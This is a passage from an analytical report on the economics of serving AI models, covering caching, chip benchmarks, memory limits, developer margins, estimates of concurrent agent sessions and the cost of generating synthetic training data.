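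Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to speed up decode. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, which requires reading little more from memory than producing one token does. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first one that doesn't match its own prediction. Epoch AI puts the gain at about threefold for decode and 1.6 to 2 times for the whole request, since prefill doesn't benefit. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, but this doesn't slow decode as long as memory is the bottleneck. The gain disappears once a batch is large enough for arithmetic to become the bottleneck.

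For agents, prompt caching may matter most. An agent calls the model again after every tool it uses, and each call contains the entire history. Suppose a session adds 1,000 tokens per call for 100 calls. If the chips reprocess the history every time, they process about 5 million tokens, at a minimum cost of $0.28. If the operator keeps the KV cache between calls, the chips process only 100,000 tokens, for about half a cent.

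The saved cache occupies memory even while the agent is waiting for a tool to finish. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared two Nvidia chips, the B300 and the B200, on replayed coding sessions with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 servers ran 384 sessions at once and read 91% of the cached text they needed from the chips' own memory. The B200 servers ran 196 sessions and read 73% from the chips' memory and nearly 20% from the servers' slower ordinary memory. A B300 has about 50% more memory than a B200, but it had room for about twice as much cache (43 million tokens against 22 million) because the model's weights take up the same space on both.

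A cache also doesn't help if the next call goes to a chip that doesn't hold it. In one configuration with the model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that the system reused only 28.8% of the text, though 96% was reusable in principle. Sessions had gone to the wrong chips, which had to process up to 300,000 tokens again.

Finally, an operator can use separate chips for prefill and decode. When the same chips do both, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Chunked prefill reduces this delay by reading the prompt in slices between decode steps, using arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. Splitting the chips into two pools also lets the operator choose hardware and batch sizes to suit each phase. But each pool needs a full copy of the weights, and the KV cache has to cross the network between them. If the mix of long prompts and long answers changes, one pool sits idle while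 the other has a queue.

Such splitting has uneven results. Quilici and colleagues used it to get their best DeepSeek results from Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, but on AMD's MI355X it brought a slight gain at high throughput and made fast responses worse. It can also cause errors that a benchmark measuring only speed would miss. In a test with a shared text of 127,500 tokens, a system of this kind retrieved only 2 of 128 planted facts because parts of the cache were in the wrong positions. After a repair, it retrieved all 128.

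### Speed for the user against output per chip

The best public measurements of these trade-offs come from InferenceX, a benchmark that the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis runs on real chips with freely downloadable models. According to *About InferenceX*, the firm reruns a test whenever the software or hardware configuration changes and publishes the logs. The benchmark's older workloads have fixed lengths, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens ("8K/1K").

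AgentX, which SemiAnalysis added in August 2026, replays 393 sessions that its own staff ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It replaces the original text but keeps its length, the pauses and the way the agent starts subagents. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. One firm's coding sessions may not be typical. Another agent benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. Nvidia says the benchmark's requests average about 27,000 tokens.

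Two SemiAnalysis pages, *Agentic Inference Costs* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, give costs at fixed speeds per user. The table shows these costs for Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active.

| System | 8K/1K at 50 tokens per second | 8K/1K at 200 tokens per second | AgentX at 200 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | $0.036 | $0.119 | $0.019 |
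| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | $0.040 | $0.595 | $0.014 |
| AMD MI355X | $0.051 | cannot reach it | no result |

On the B300, quadrupling the speed for each user more than triples the cost of a token. On the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, it raises the cost 15-fold, though part of that increase is due to a switch from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers between the two tests. The cost rises for the same reason in the running example, where 16 H100s must finish each step in 5 milliseconds to give each user 200 tokens a second. In that time they can read only enough weights for about three users, so a million tokens would cost around $15, compared with $0.69 at 50 tokens a second.

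The AgentX figures are lower than the 8K/1K figures even though the requests are much longer. This makes sense only if SemiAnalysis divides the cost by all tokens, including cached input that needs almost no work. So these costs can't be compared with the example's cost per output token, and the last column can't be compared with the other two. Comparisons within a column are safer, and show that the ranking depends on the workload. The GB300 costs five times as much as the B300 for short requests at 200 tokens a second, but a quarter less for agents. Here too the number formats differ, so the hardware accounts for only part of the reversal.

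Speed per user doesn't include the wait before the first token. Quilici and colleagues say that in services for agents, nine out of ten requests usually get their first token within a limit of between 0.2 and 5 seconds, depending on the service. A software change that made the chips alternate between reading prompts and writing answers raised output by 141% on DeepSeek V4 Pro but lengthened the median wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That wait would be too long for a chat, but the extra output would justify it for work with no user waiting, such as generating training data overnight.

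Software also changes the results from month to month. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until August 21, when new optimisations put the B200 ahead. The comparisons depend on SemiAnalysis's assumptions about what each chip costs to own or rent. A lender can use InferenceX to see which chips are falling behind, but a six-month-old result may be a poor guide to what the same hardware can do now.

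### Which chip properties matter for serving

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 shows the value of memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* points out that the H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and delivers up to 1.9 times the throughput on a model with 70 billion parameters. Wing is an investment firm and the figure is an upper limit, but the running example gives a similar result.

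An H200 has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB per second of memory bandwidth. With 256 users and contexts of 8,000 tokens, 16 H200s would generate 1.4 times as many tokens as 16 H100s, which is the ratio of their bandwidths. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the H200s would have room for 280 users, compared with 62 on the H100s, and would generate 3.7 times as many tokens. Someone renting chips for long agent sessions could therefore pay up to 3.7 times the rent of an H100 for an H200 and break even on decode. For prefill, the H200 would be worth no extra rent. This is also why export rules may limit memory bandwidth separately from arithmetic speed.

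Fast links between chips matter when a model is too large for one server. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a single B200 server, according to Quilici and colleagues. For MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, ordinary servers with B200s or B300s were more economical than racks of 72 linked chips, whose price includes the links even if a model doesn't need them.

Older chips fall behind fastest on long contexts. H200s were competitive at serving DeepSeek V4 Pro with few sessions at a time, but fell behind with many because they ran out of memory. On Qwen3.5 in AgentX, a B300 using 4-bit numbers did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100. At that ratio, the example's fleet of H100s would be a poor choice for serving coding agents unless newer chips were sold out.

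No single ratio of arithmetic to memory suits every job. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that data centres should combine several kinds of hardware because agents vary so much in how much arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity they need. Anthropic can do this to some extent because it uses several kinds of hardware.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, an alternative to H100-equivalents that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Its standard request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

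By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much larger lead than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth is 4.2 to 5.1, reflecting uncertainty about how many chips of each kind manufacturers shipped.

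Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. According to iXBT, they made up 50% of the world's 8-bit compute in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents, so they provide 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of compute as the other chips in use. A fleet of Blackwell chips could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as a fleet of average older or rival chips with the same number of H100-equivalents.

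The index measures potential performance, however, and assumes equally good software on every chip. When Epoch AI tested it with Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would be unaffected if other chips fell short by the same proportion, but older chips often have better-tuned software, and newer ones often improve after release. The 4.6 figure also applies to only one kind of work. Capacity probably grew less for short chats, where memory is less of a constraint.

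Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. Epoch AI estimates that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, will be a factor of about 2.2 per chip.

Nvidia's own figures for Vera Rubin are far higher. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claimed up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agent workloads. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* noted that the result was awaiting review by SemiAnalysis. In November, ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reported a preliminary Nvidia result of more than ten times the throughput per watt on Kimi K3 at equal response speed.

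One ratio is per unit of power and the other is per chip, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 2.2 and 30. The words "up to" probably explain more of it. Every system has a maximum speed per user, and as it nears that speed, its batch shrinks to a few users and its output per chip falls sharply. A comparison at a speed the older system can barely reach will give a very large ratio. The MI355X can't reach 200 tokens per second, so a comparison with it at that speed would give an infinite ratio. The right multiple for valuing older chips therefore depends on the speed customers need.

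### Chips built mainly for inference

Since decode needs so little arithmetic, a designer can try to build a chip around memory instead. Groq took this approach furthest. Its processor keeps the weights in memory on the chip itself, which is far faster than the separate memory stacks beside an H100's processor but holds very little. Caballo Compute's *InferBench* lists a capacity of about 230 MB and an estimated internal bandwidth of 80 TB per second, 24 times the H100's. The example's model would need more than 4,300 of these chips to hold its weights, and more for the caches. This design could suit customers who will pay for very fast answers, but it makes serving many long contexts difficult.

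Google has split its product line, and SemiAnalysis describes one of the chips, the TPU 8i, as inference-only. Its new network layout roughly halves the steps data takes between chips, which helps sparse models because they send each token to whichever chips hold the weights it needs. The software company Pinggy also lists the TPU 8i as having three times as much on-chip memory, for long KV caches. Pinggy describes Amazon's Inferentia2, another serving chip, as a way to save money only if the model and software are compatible with it. SemiAnalysis lists OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, among the hardware that InferenceX tests.

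An owner of inference-only chips can't use them for training when customer demand is low, so the chips' value depends more on demand for inference than an H100's does. A developer can also keep such chips busy with its own data generation, agents and rollouts, most of which can tolerate a minute's delay before the first token.

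## From serving capacity to revenue and numbers of AI workers

A chip's owner or renter pays for every hour but earns revenue only when customers buy tokens. The chip's average hourly revenue is the number of tokens it can process in an hour, multiplied by the price per token and the share of hours sold, minus discounts and the fees of partners, such as cloud companies that resell the model.

This example uses the request from the previous section, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and assumes that 256 users share 16 H100s running at realistic speeds. Reading the prompt occupies the 16 chips for 0.08 seconds. Writing the answer takes 72 seconds, but the 256 users share that time, so it adds 0.28 seconds per request. The system therefore completes about 630 requests per chip each hour. We also assume, with invented figures, that the developer charges $1 per million input tokens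 and $5 per million output tokens, sells 60% of its chip hours, gives discounts of 20% on average and pays a tenth of its revenue to partners.

```
8,000 × $1/million + 1,000 × $5/million = $0.013 per request
630 requests × $0.013                   = $8.19 per chip-hour at list price
× 0.6 (share of hours sold)             = $4.91
× 0.8 (after discounts)                 = $3.93 of revenue
× 0.9 (after partner fees)              = $3.54
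```

The chip costs $2 an hour, which leaves $1.54 for research, staff and everything else. The fleet brings in $310 million a year after fees and costs $175 million a year to rent. The serving margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the model, is 49%, or 39% after partner fees.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Left per chip-hour, before rent |
| --- | --- |
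| None | $3.54 |
| 32 users at a time instead of 256 | $0.59 |
| Chips reach their rated speeds | $9.83 |
| 90% of hours sold | $5.31 |
| Token prices halved | $1.77 |
| No discounts | $4.42 |
| Partner fee of 30% | $2.75 |

The number of simultaneous users matters most. At these prices, a developer with a good model but too few customers earns far less than the rent. In practice, the number of simultaneous users overlaps with the share of hours sold, because in quiet hours chips usually run small batches rather than sit idle.

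Agents change the revenue calculation because most of their input is text the chips have already processed. NVIDIA puts the usual discount for such cached input at about 90%, and says that 95 to 98% of a coding agent's input is commonly already in the cache. At the example's prices, a call with 127,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new ones and 400 tokens of output brings in 1.6 cents, four-fifths of it for the cached text. A chip can handle roughly 400 such calls an hour, worth $6.40 at list price, or $1.20 if cached text were free. The charge for cached tokens in effect pays for the memory that holds them, but it may not cover the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. If every session waits half the time with its cache still on the chips, hourly revenue per chip drops from $6.40 to about $3.70.

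Subscription revenue needs to be estimated separately, because a subscriber who uses the model twice as much pays half as much per token. According to Observer, usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a price per token is a reasonable starting point for estimating that company's revenue.

### What Anthropic earns on its compute

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the prospectus. That spending covers all of the company's compute, most of which goes to research and internal use. Revenue per dollar of serving costs alone rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 in the first half of 2026, so the serving margin rose from 12% to 85%.

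The 85% margin leaves out several costs. Free use of Claude appears elsewhere in the accounts, and counting it at the maximum of $640 million would lower the margin to 81%. Partner fees and marketing bring the 85% down to 66%. Subtracting all compute costs, including those for research, leaves 45% of revenue.

Anthropic attributes the rise in revenue per compute dollar to the timing of its purchases. It had bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill stayed roughly as planned while demand surged. That explains why spending didn't rise with revenue, but not how the chips could generate so much more of it. Fuller batches, better software, cheaper chips and a shift to more expensive models could all have contributed, and the published figures don't separate them. The shortage of compute must have helped too, since a company that turns customers away has few idle chips. I would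 therefore be wary of using 85% to value chips in a market where supply has caught up with demand.

 Anthropic itself warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue it will support.

### The price of buying compute late

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Rijo quotes the company's two main reasons, which were the $5.0 billion of short-term compute mentioned earlier and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so expensive compute didn't cause the loss alone. The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and stock-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%, and Nolan attributes this largely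 to the short-term compute.

According to Observer's figures, compute spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.72. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the two quarters and compute spending by about $4.3 billion, or about $1.25 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Some of the new compute went to research, so this ratio doesn't measure the return on serving.

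Anthropic doesn't say how much more it paid for this compute than it would have under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, it accounted for $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion. Even a 13% premium would have been as large as the quarter's loss.

Paying such a premium can still make sense. In the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving compute brought in $6.84, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If chips cost twice as much, a dollar would still bring in about $2.75 after those expenses, provided that the additional customers paid as much as the existing ones. A developer with customers waiting can therefore afford to bid far above the usual rent, and a chip owner with uncommitted capacity can capture part of the developer's margin. An owner who has already leased out the same chips for five years gets nothing extra, so the contract may matter as much to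 a lender as the chips do.

Buying early is cheaper but carries a different risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases for five years. The chips serve as collateral, and Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The largest portion of the debt pays 5.75% interest. The unguaranteed portion pays 8.5% and is also repaid last. Investors evidently want more than Anthropic's promise and the chips' resale value before they will lend at a low rate.

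Observer reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It must pay this regardless of customer demand. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with long-term capacity of its own, which will save money only if demand keeps up.

The example's rent is in line with what large developers pay. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put their annual rent at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. The example's fleet costs $175 million for 14.5 megawatts, or about $12 billion per gigawatt.

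### DeepSeek, OpenAI and the Chinese market

An earlier, much-quoted calculation also gave an 85% margin. In *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving in late February 2025. It used an average of 227 servers with eight H800 chips each, which cost $87,072 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The servers received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them already cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At the list prices of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, all these tokens would have brought in $562,027, or $6.45 per dollar of compute.

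DeepSeek called this income theoretical and said its real income was much lower because it charged less for V3, its other model, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. The cost figure also left out research and counted servers only while they were serving, since DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training when traffic fell at night. The resemblance to Anthropic's 85% is a coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is based on money it actually earned.

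The physical figures from that day are more useful than the margin. Each chip generated about 3.9 million tokens an hour, six times as many as in the running example. DeepSeek's models had only 37 billion active parameters, and the cache supplied over half of the input. DeepSeek needed to collect 15% of the theoretical income to cover the assumed rent.

OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's cloud bill at $16.3 billion, which implies $0.80 of revenue per dollar spent on compute. If half of the bill went to serving, OpenAI kept about 38% of its revenue after serving costs, close to the 40% that The Information reported for Anthropic in the same year. This comparison is weak because the half share is approximate and OpenAI recorded only a fifth of the revenue from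 its models on Microsoft's cloud.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable for 2026. Its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI, and its business is moving toward agents. OpenAI reported that its coding agent Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens in June, according to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used serving program.

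China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Chinese firms also have fewer chips, so the gap in revenue per chip is smaller. Some of their income is indirect, since a company that gives away a model may earn the money back through advertising or its cloud business. A calculation based on token prices would not count that income.

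### How a falling price can raise the value of a chip

Suppose better software lets every chip process four times as many tokens per hour, and competition forces developers to pass on the whole saving. The price per token falls by three-quarters. A fully used chip brings in as much revenue as before, since the developer sells four times as many tokens from it at a quarter of the price. Whether the chip stays fully used depends on how many more tokens customers buy.

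Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity, *e*, is constant:

```
growth in tokens demanded     = 4^e
growth in chip-hours demanded = 4^e ÷ 4
```

Demand for chip-hours falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy twice as many tokens, but serving them takes only half as many chip-hours, so half of the chips are idle and rents fall. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy eight times as many tokens, which takes twice as many chip-hours, so rents rise until supply catches up.

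The owner of an old chip does worse when prices fall because of better hardware. The chip's output stays the same but sells for a quarter of the price. In the running example, the $3.54 left per chip-hour would shrink to $0.89, less than half the rent. In the benchmark cited in the previous section, Nvidia's B300 did 12 times as much agent work per dollar as the H100. If B300s were plentiful, an H100 would have to rent for about $0.17 an hour to compete for that work.

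A developer can also lower prices by accepting a smaller margin. Chip owners may not notice at first, since the developer will keep paying rent on the chips as long as revenue from serving covers it.

All of these are happening at once. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, without reducing its margins. Nolan reports that price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Higher usage more than made up for this, and revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. These figures don't measure elasticity, however, because the models improved over the same months and Anthropic had more compute to sell.

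Agents' token use has grown faster than chips' capacity to serve it, at least on one platform. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. Agents' token use there grew 14-fold in the six months to August 2026, while human use grew 2.8-fold. Li estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year. But over 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which take much less computation, so the 14-fold figure overstates the growth in demand for chips.

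SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, the guest in the interview mentioned above, argued in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. An old chip can gain value if newer models make its tokens more useful and new chips are scarce, but neither condition is permanent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Data-centre chips that serve only year-old capabilities may therefore end up competing with customers' own computers.

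### Counting sessions instead of dollars

The example's fleet can hold 625 copies of the model, at 16 chips per copy. With 256 sessions on each copy, it runs 160,000 sessions at once, and the rent comes to $0.125 per session-hour. These sessions have 8,000 tokens of context, which is short for an agent. The coding sessions in the AgentX benchmark have a median input of 142,000 tokens, according to vLLM. With 262,000 tokens of context, only 30 sessions fit on a copy, so the fleet runs 18,750 at once and the rent rises to $1.07 per session-hour.

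Epoch AI has made the same kind of estimate for the whole industry. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) therefore used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made, then multiplied that by the number of agents one chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

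Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run concurrently on frontier models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model that anyone can download. The estimate depends heavily on the number of agents per chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* also reports the previous section's figure of 384 sessions on a B300 server, which is 48 per chip if the server has the usual eight chips. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need around 40 million chips, and the frontier estimate would be only one to four agents per chip on the same hardware. Epoch AI may have used somewhat different rates. Outsiders can test an open model on their own hardware, but for closed models Epoch AI has to estimate the rate partly from the cost of an hour of agent use.

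The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It assumes that all of the hardware runs agents, but developers will want to use much of it for training and experiments. Li and Bye also note that delays in building data centres could keep chips out of service.

Li and Bye also calculate that if only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, the agents would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The two figures are consistent only if prices fall by roughly 60 to 80% or much of that capacity goes unsold. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to prevent a glut.

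### Why a session is not a worker

An agent can run for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee works. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert their frontier estimate into the working hours of about 140 million to 700 million people. By the same ratio, the example's 160,000 sessions match the hours of 672,000 employees. The conversion doesn't measure how much an agent accomplishes in an hour.

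In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two most capable, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they are closer to a job than most benchmarks. A model session that fails at a whole job can still be useful for parts of it, and can often do them faster than any employee could.

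Sessions also don't correspond one-to-one with jobs. A coding agent may start several subagents for one assignment, and each counts as a session. Many sessions spend part of their time waiting for a program to finish or for a person to reply.

The choice of unit can change the estimated number of AI workers enormously. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million digital workers in October 2025. Another method in the same article, which assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI cautioned that even the larger number didn't mean 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, because current systems couldn't do everything people do.

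### Can whoever trains a model run millions of copies?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him alongside an older estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel, each writing 10 words a second.

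Training a model takes far more computation than using it to write a single answer, so the chips used for training can run many instances of the model once training ends. The developer can copy the finished weights onto all of these chips at almost no cost. If one instance can do useful work, the developer gets a large workforce at once, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and can't be copied.

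Memory limits the example's fleet to far fewer sessions than its compute could support. During training, the fleet performs 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and a session that writes 14 tokens per second needs 2.8 × 10^12, so there is enough compute for 1.2 million sessions. Memory allows only 160,000 with short contexts, and 18,750 with 262,000 tokens each. For long agent work, the simple version of the argument, which a FLOP count seems to support, is therefore too optimistic by a factor of more than 60.

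Larger fleets can still run millions of sessions. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 174 times the size of the example's, which would allow roughly 3 million long sessions, assuming the same memory and bandwidth per H100-equivalent. So Amodei's number is plausible for the largest developers, but reaching his speed at the same time is harder. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading developer will run about 1 million superintelligent copies on 6% of its compute, each producing 500 words a second. That is more than 600 tokens a second, while 16 H100s could give a single user at most 535, even at their rated speed. The forecast depends on its assumptions of specialised inference chips and large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

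The training fleet isn't a firm upper limit on how many copies a developer can run, either. If the copies earn more than it costs to rent the chips they run on, the developer can rent more chips, although its rivals will be bidding for them too. Anthropic's third quarter shows how expensive renting at short notice can be. Anyone with enough chips can also run many copies of an open model as agents, even a company or government that has never trained a frontier system.

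Supervision may limit the number of sessions more than memory does. If each of the 160,000 sessions needed one minute of a person's attention per hour, about 2,700 people would have to be on duty at any time. Covering nights and weekends would take a staff of around 11,200. More reliable agents would need less checking, and agents can check one another, but someone still has to decide what the sessions should work on.

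In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel finishes many problems faster but adds little to a system's ability to solve harder ones, and that the gains in ability shrink quickly and may stop. He concedes that the experimental data are sparse, and his curves for a billion agents extend far beyond what anyone has tested. His argument matters most for research, including AI research by agents, and less for a business with a million separate customer requests, because each additional session can handle one of them.

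## Generating synthetic training data

The developer can use the example fleet's sessions to serve customers or to generate text for training its next model. Generation can run at night or on small, scattered sites if necessary. Whether it is worth the chip-hours depends mostly on how large the generating model is and how much of its output the developer discards.

### What developers generate

Developers use rewritten web text mainly for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model reads trillions of tokens of general text. A generator model receives a web page and an instruction, for example to turn the page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so a small model can do the rewriting. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, calls this method source rephrasing and lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and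 GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using it heavily or gaining from it.

A generator can also write new texts from seed material, such as a topic, some keywords or a few documents. This helps with subjects on which little text exists. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) expanded articles totalling 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of new text, then used it to teach a model with 8 billion parameters what the articles contained. Paraphrasing the same articles worked less well, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens because test scores were clearly lower and rising more slowly.

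Microsoft made this approach well known by training its Phi models on generated "textbooks". According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 Phi-4 report argued that such text improves reasoning once adding web text brings little further gain. The report also acknowledged that it weakens a model's grasp of facts and may lead the model to make up more false claims.

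Answers from a stronger model are useful in post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. The developer collects questions, has the stronger model answer them, and trains a weaker model on the answers. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models.

For mathematics and programming, a developer can keep only the reasoning that leads to a correct result. The model writes out its steps and an answer, and a checker compares the answer with the known one or runs the program against tests. The surviving traces can be better than the model's average work, because the checker adds information that the model didn't have. Moonshot generated demonstrations of tool use for Kimi K2 in a similar way, with simulated and real tools and a check on correctness. (Attempts that a model learns from during the same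 run belong to reinforcement learning.)

### From a web page to training text

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes most of a rewriting pipeline. Moonshot starts with high-quality text and writes several prompts for rewriting it, each with a different style or perspective. If every rewrite used the same prompt, ten versions of a page might differ in only a few words.

Models tend to shorten long texts when rewriting them all at once, so the software first splits a long document into pieces (256 tokens each in the report's illustration). The model rewrites the pieces in order, with the surrounding text as context, and the software joins the results. A fidelity check then compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with the original's to catch mistakes before training.

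Developers usually remove duplicates as well. A common method is to compute a short fingerprint from the word sequences in each document and discard documents whose fingerprints nearly match. Generated text needs this step because models reuse the same openings and examples when given similar prompts. The filter can't be too strict, though, since two versions of a page are supposed to contain the same facts.

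The last step is to mix the synthetic text with human text. Kang and colleagues got the best results with about 30% rewritten text, and *BeyondWeb* used 40%. The right share depends on the kind of synthetic text and the size of the model.

Moonshot tested its pipeline on an early version of K2, using encyclopedia text and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. After ten passes through the original text, the model answered 23.76% correctly. After ten passes through one rewritten version, it answered 27.39%, and after one pass through each of ten different versions, 28.94%. All three tests used ten passes, so the improvement came from the wording. A single rewrite produced 70% of the gain from ten with a tenth of the generation work, which may be why Moonshot rewrote each of its other collections at most twice.

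### What 5 trillion tokens cost

Suppose the example's developer wants 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, a quarter of the 20 trillion that its next model will read. If one token in four passes the filters, the current model has to write 20 trillion:

```
5 trillion ÷ 0.25              = 20 trillion tokens
2 × 100 billion × 20 trillion  = 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the training run
at 35% utilisation             = 13 days, $6.4 million
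at 10% utilisation             = 47 days, $22 million
```

The lower utilisation, 10%, is more realistic for inference. At that level, generating a quarter of the training text costs more than the $19 million training run, though it takes only a third as many operations.

The true cost could be higher or lower. If the example's chips handle 256 requests at a time, each with 8,000 tokens of context, they reach a utilisation of only 4.5%, and the 20 trillion tokens would cost $50 million. Shorter documents leave room in memory for larger batches, which raise utilisation. DeepSeek's published figures for one day of serving imply a utilisation of about 21%, counting both input and output tokens. At that rate, the cost falls to $11 million.

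These figures cover only the writing. A generator that rewrites pages also has to read them, which adds $6.4 million at 35% utilisation if the originals are as long as the rewritten versions. Having a judge model with 8 billion parameters read every candidate costs about $500,000 more.

The developer can save far more by choosing a smaller generator:

| Generator's active parameters | FLOP for 20 trillion tokens | Share of training FLOP | Cost at 10% utilisation |
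| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 4 × 10^24 | 33% | $22 million |
| 8 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.7% | $1.8 million |
| 1 billion | 4 × 10^22 | 0.3% | $225,000 |

A small model's output will probably fail the filters more often, but the model can still use less compute per accepted sample. The 8-billion-parameter generator uses as much compute per accepted sample as the large one when only 2% of its output passes, compared with 25% of the large model's.

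The same trade-off applies to reasoning traces. With the compute the example's model uses for one attempt, an 8-billion-parameter model can make about 12. If the smaller model solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 72% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 12 attempts. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.2%, so the developer still needs the larger model for the hardest problems. More attempts also produce more correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which will pass a check of the final answer alone.

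For any combination of models, the ratio of generation to training is:

```
generation FLOP ÷ training FLOP = (G × S) ÷ (3 × N × D × p)

G = active parameters of the generator
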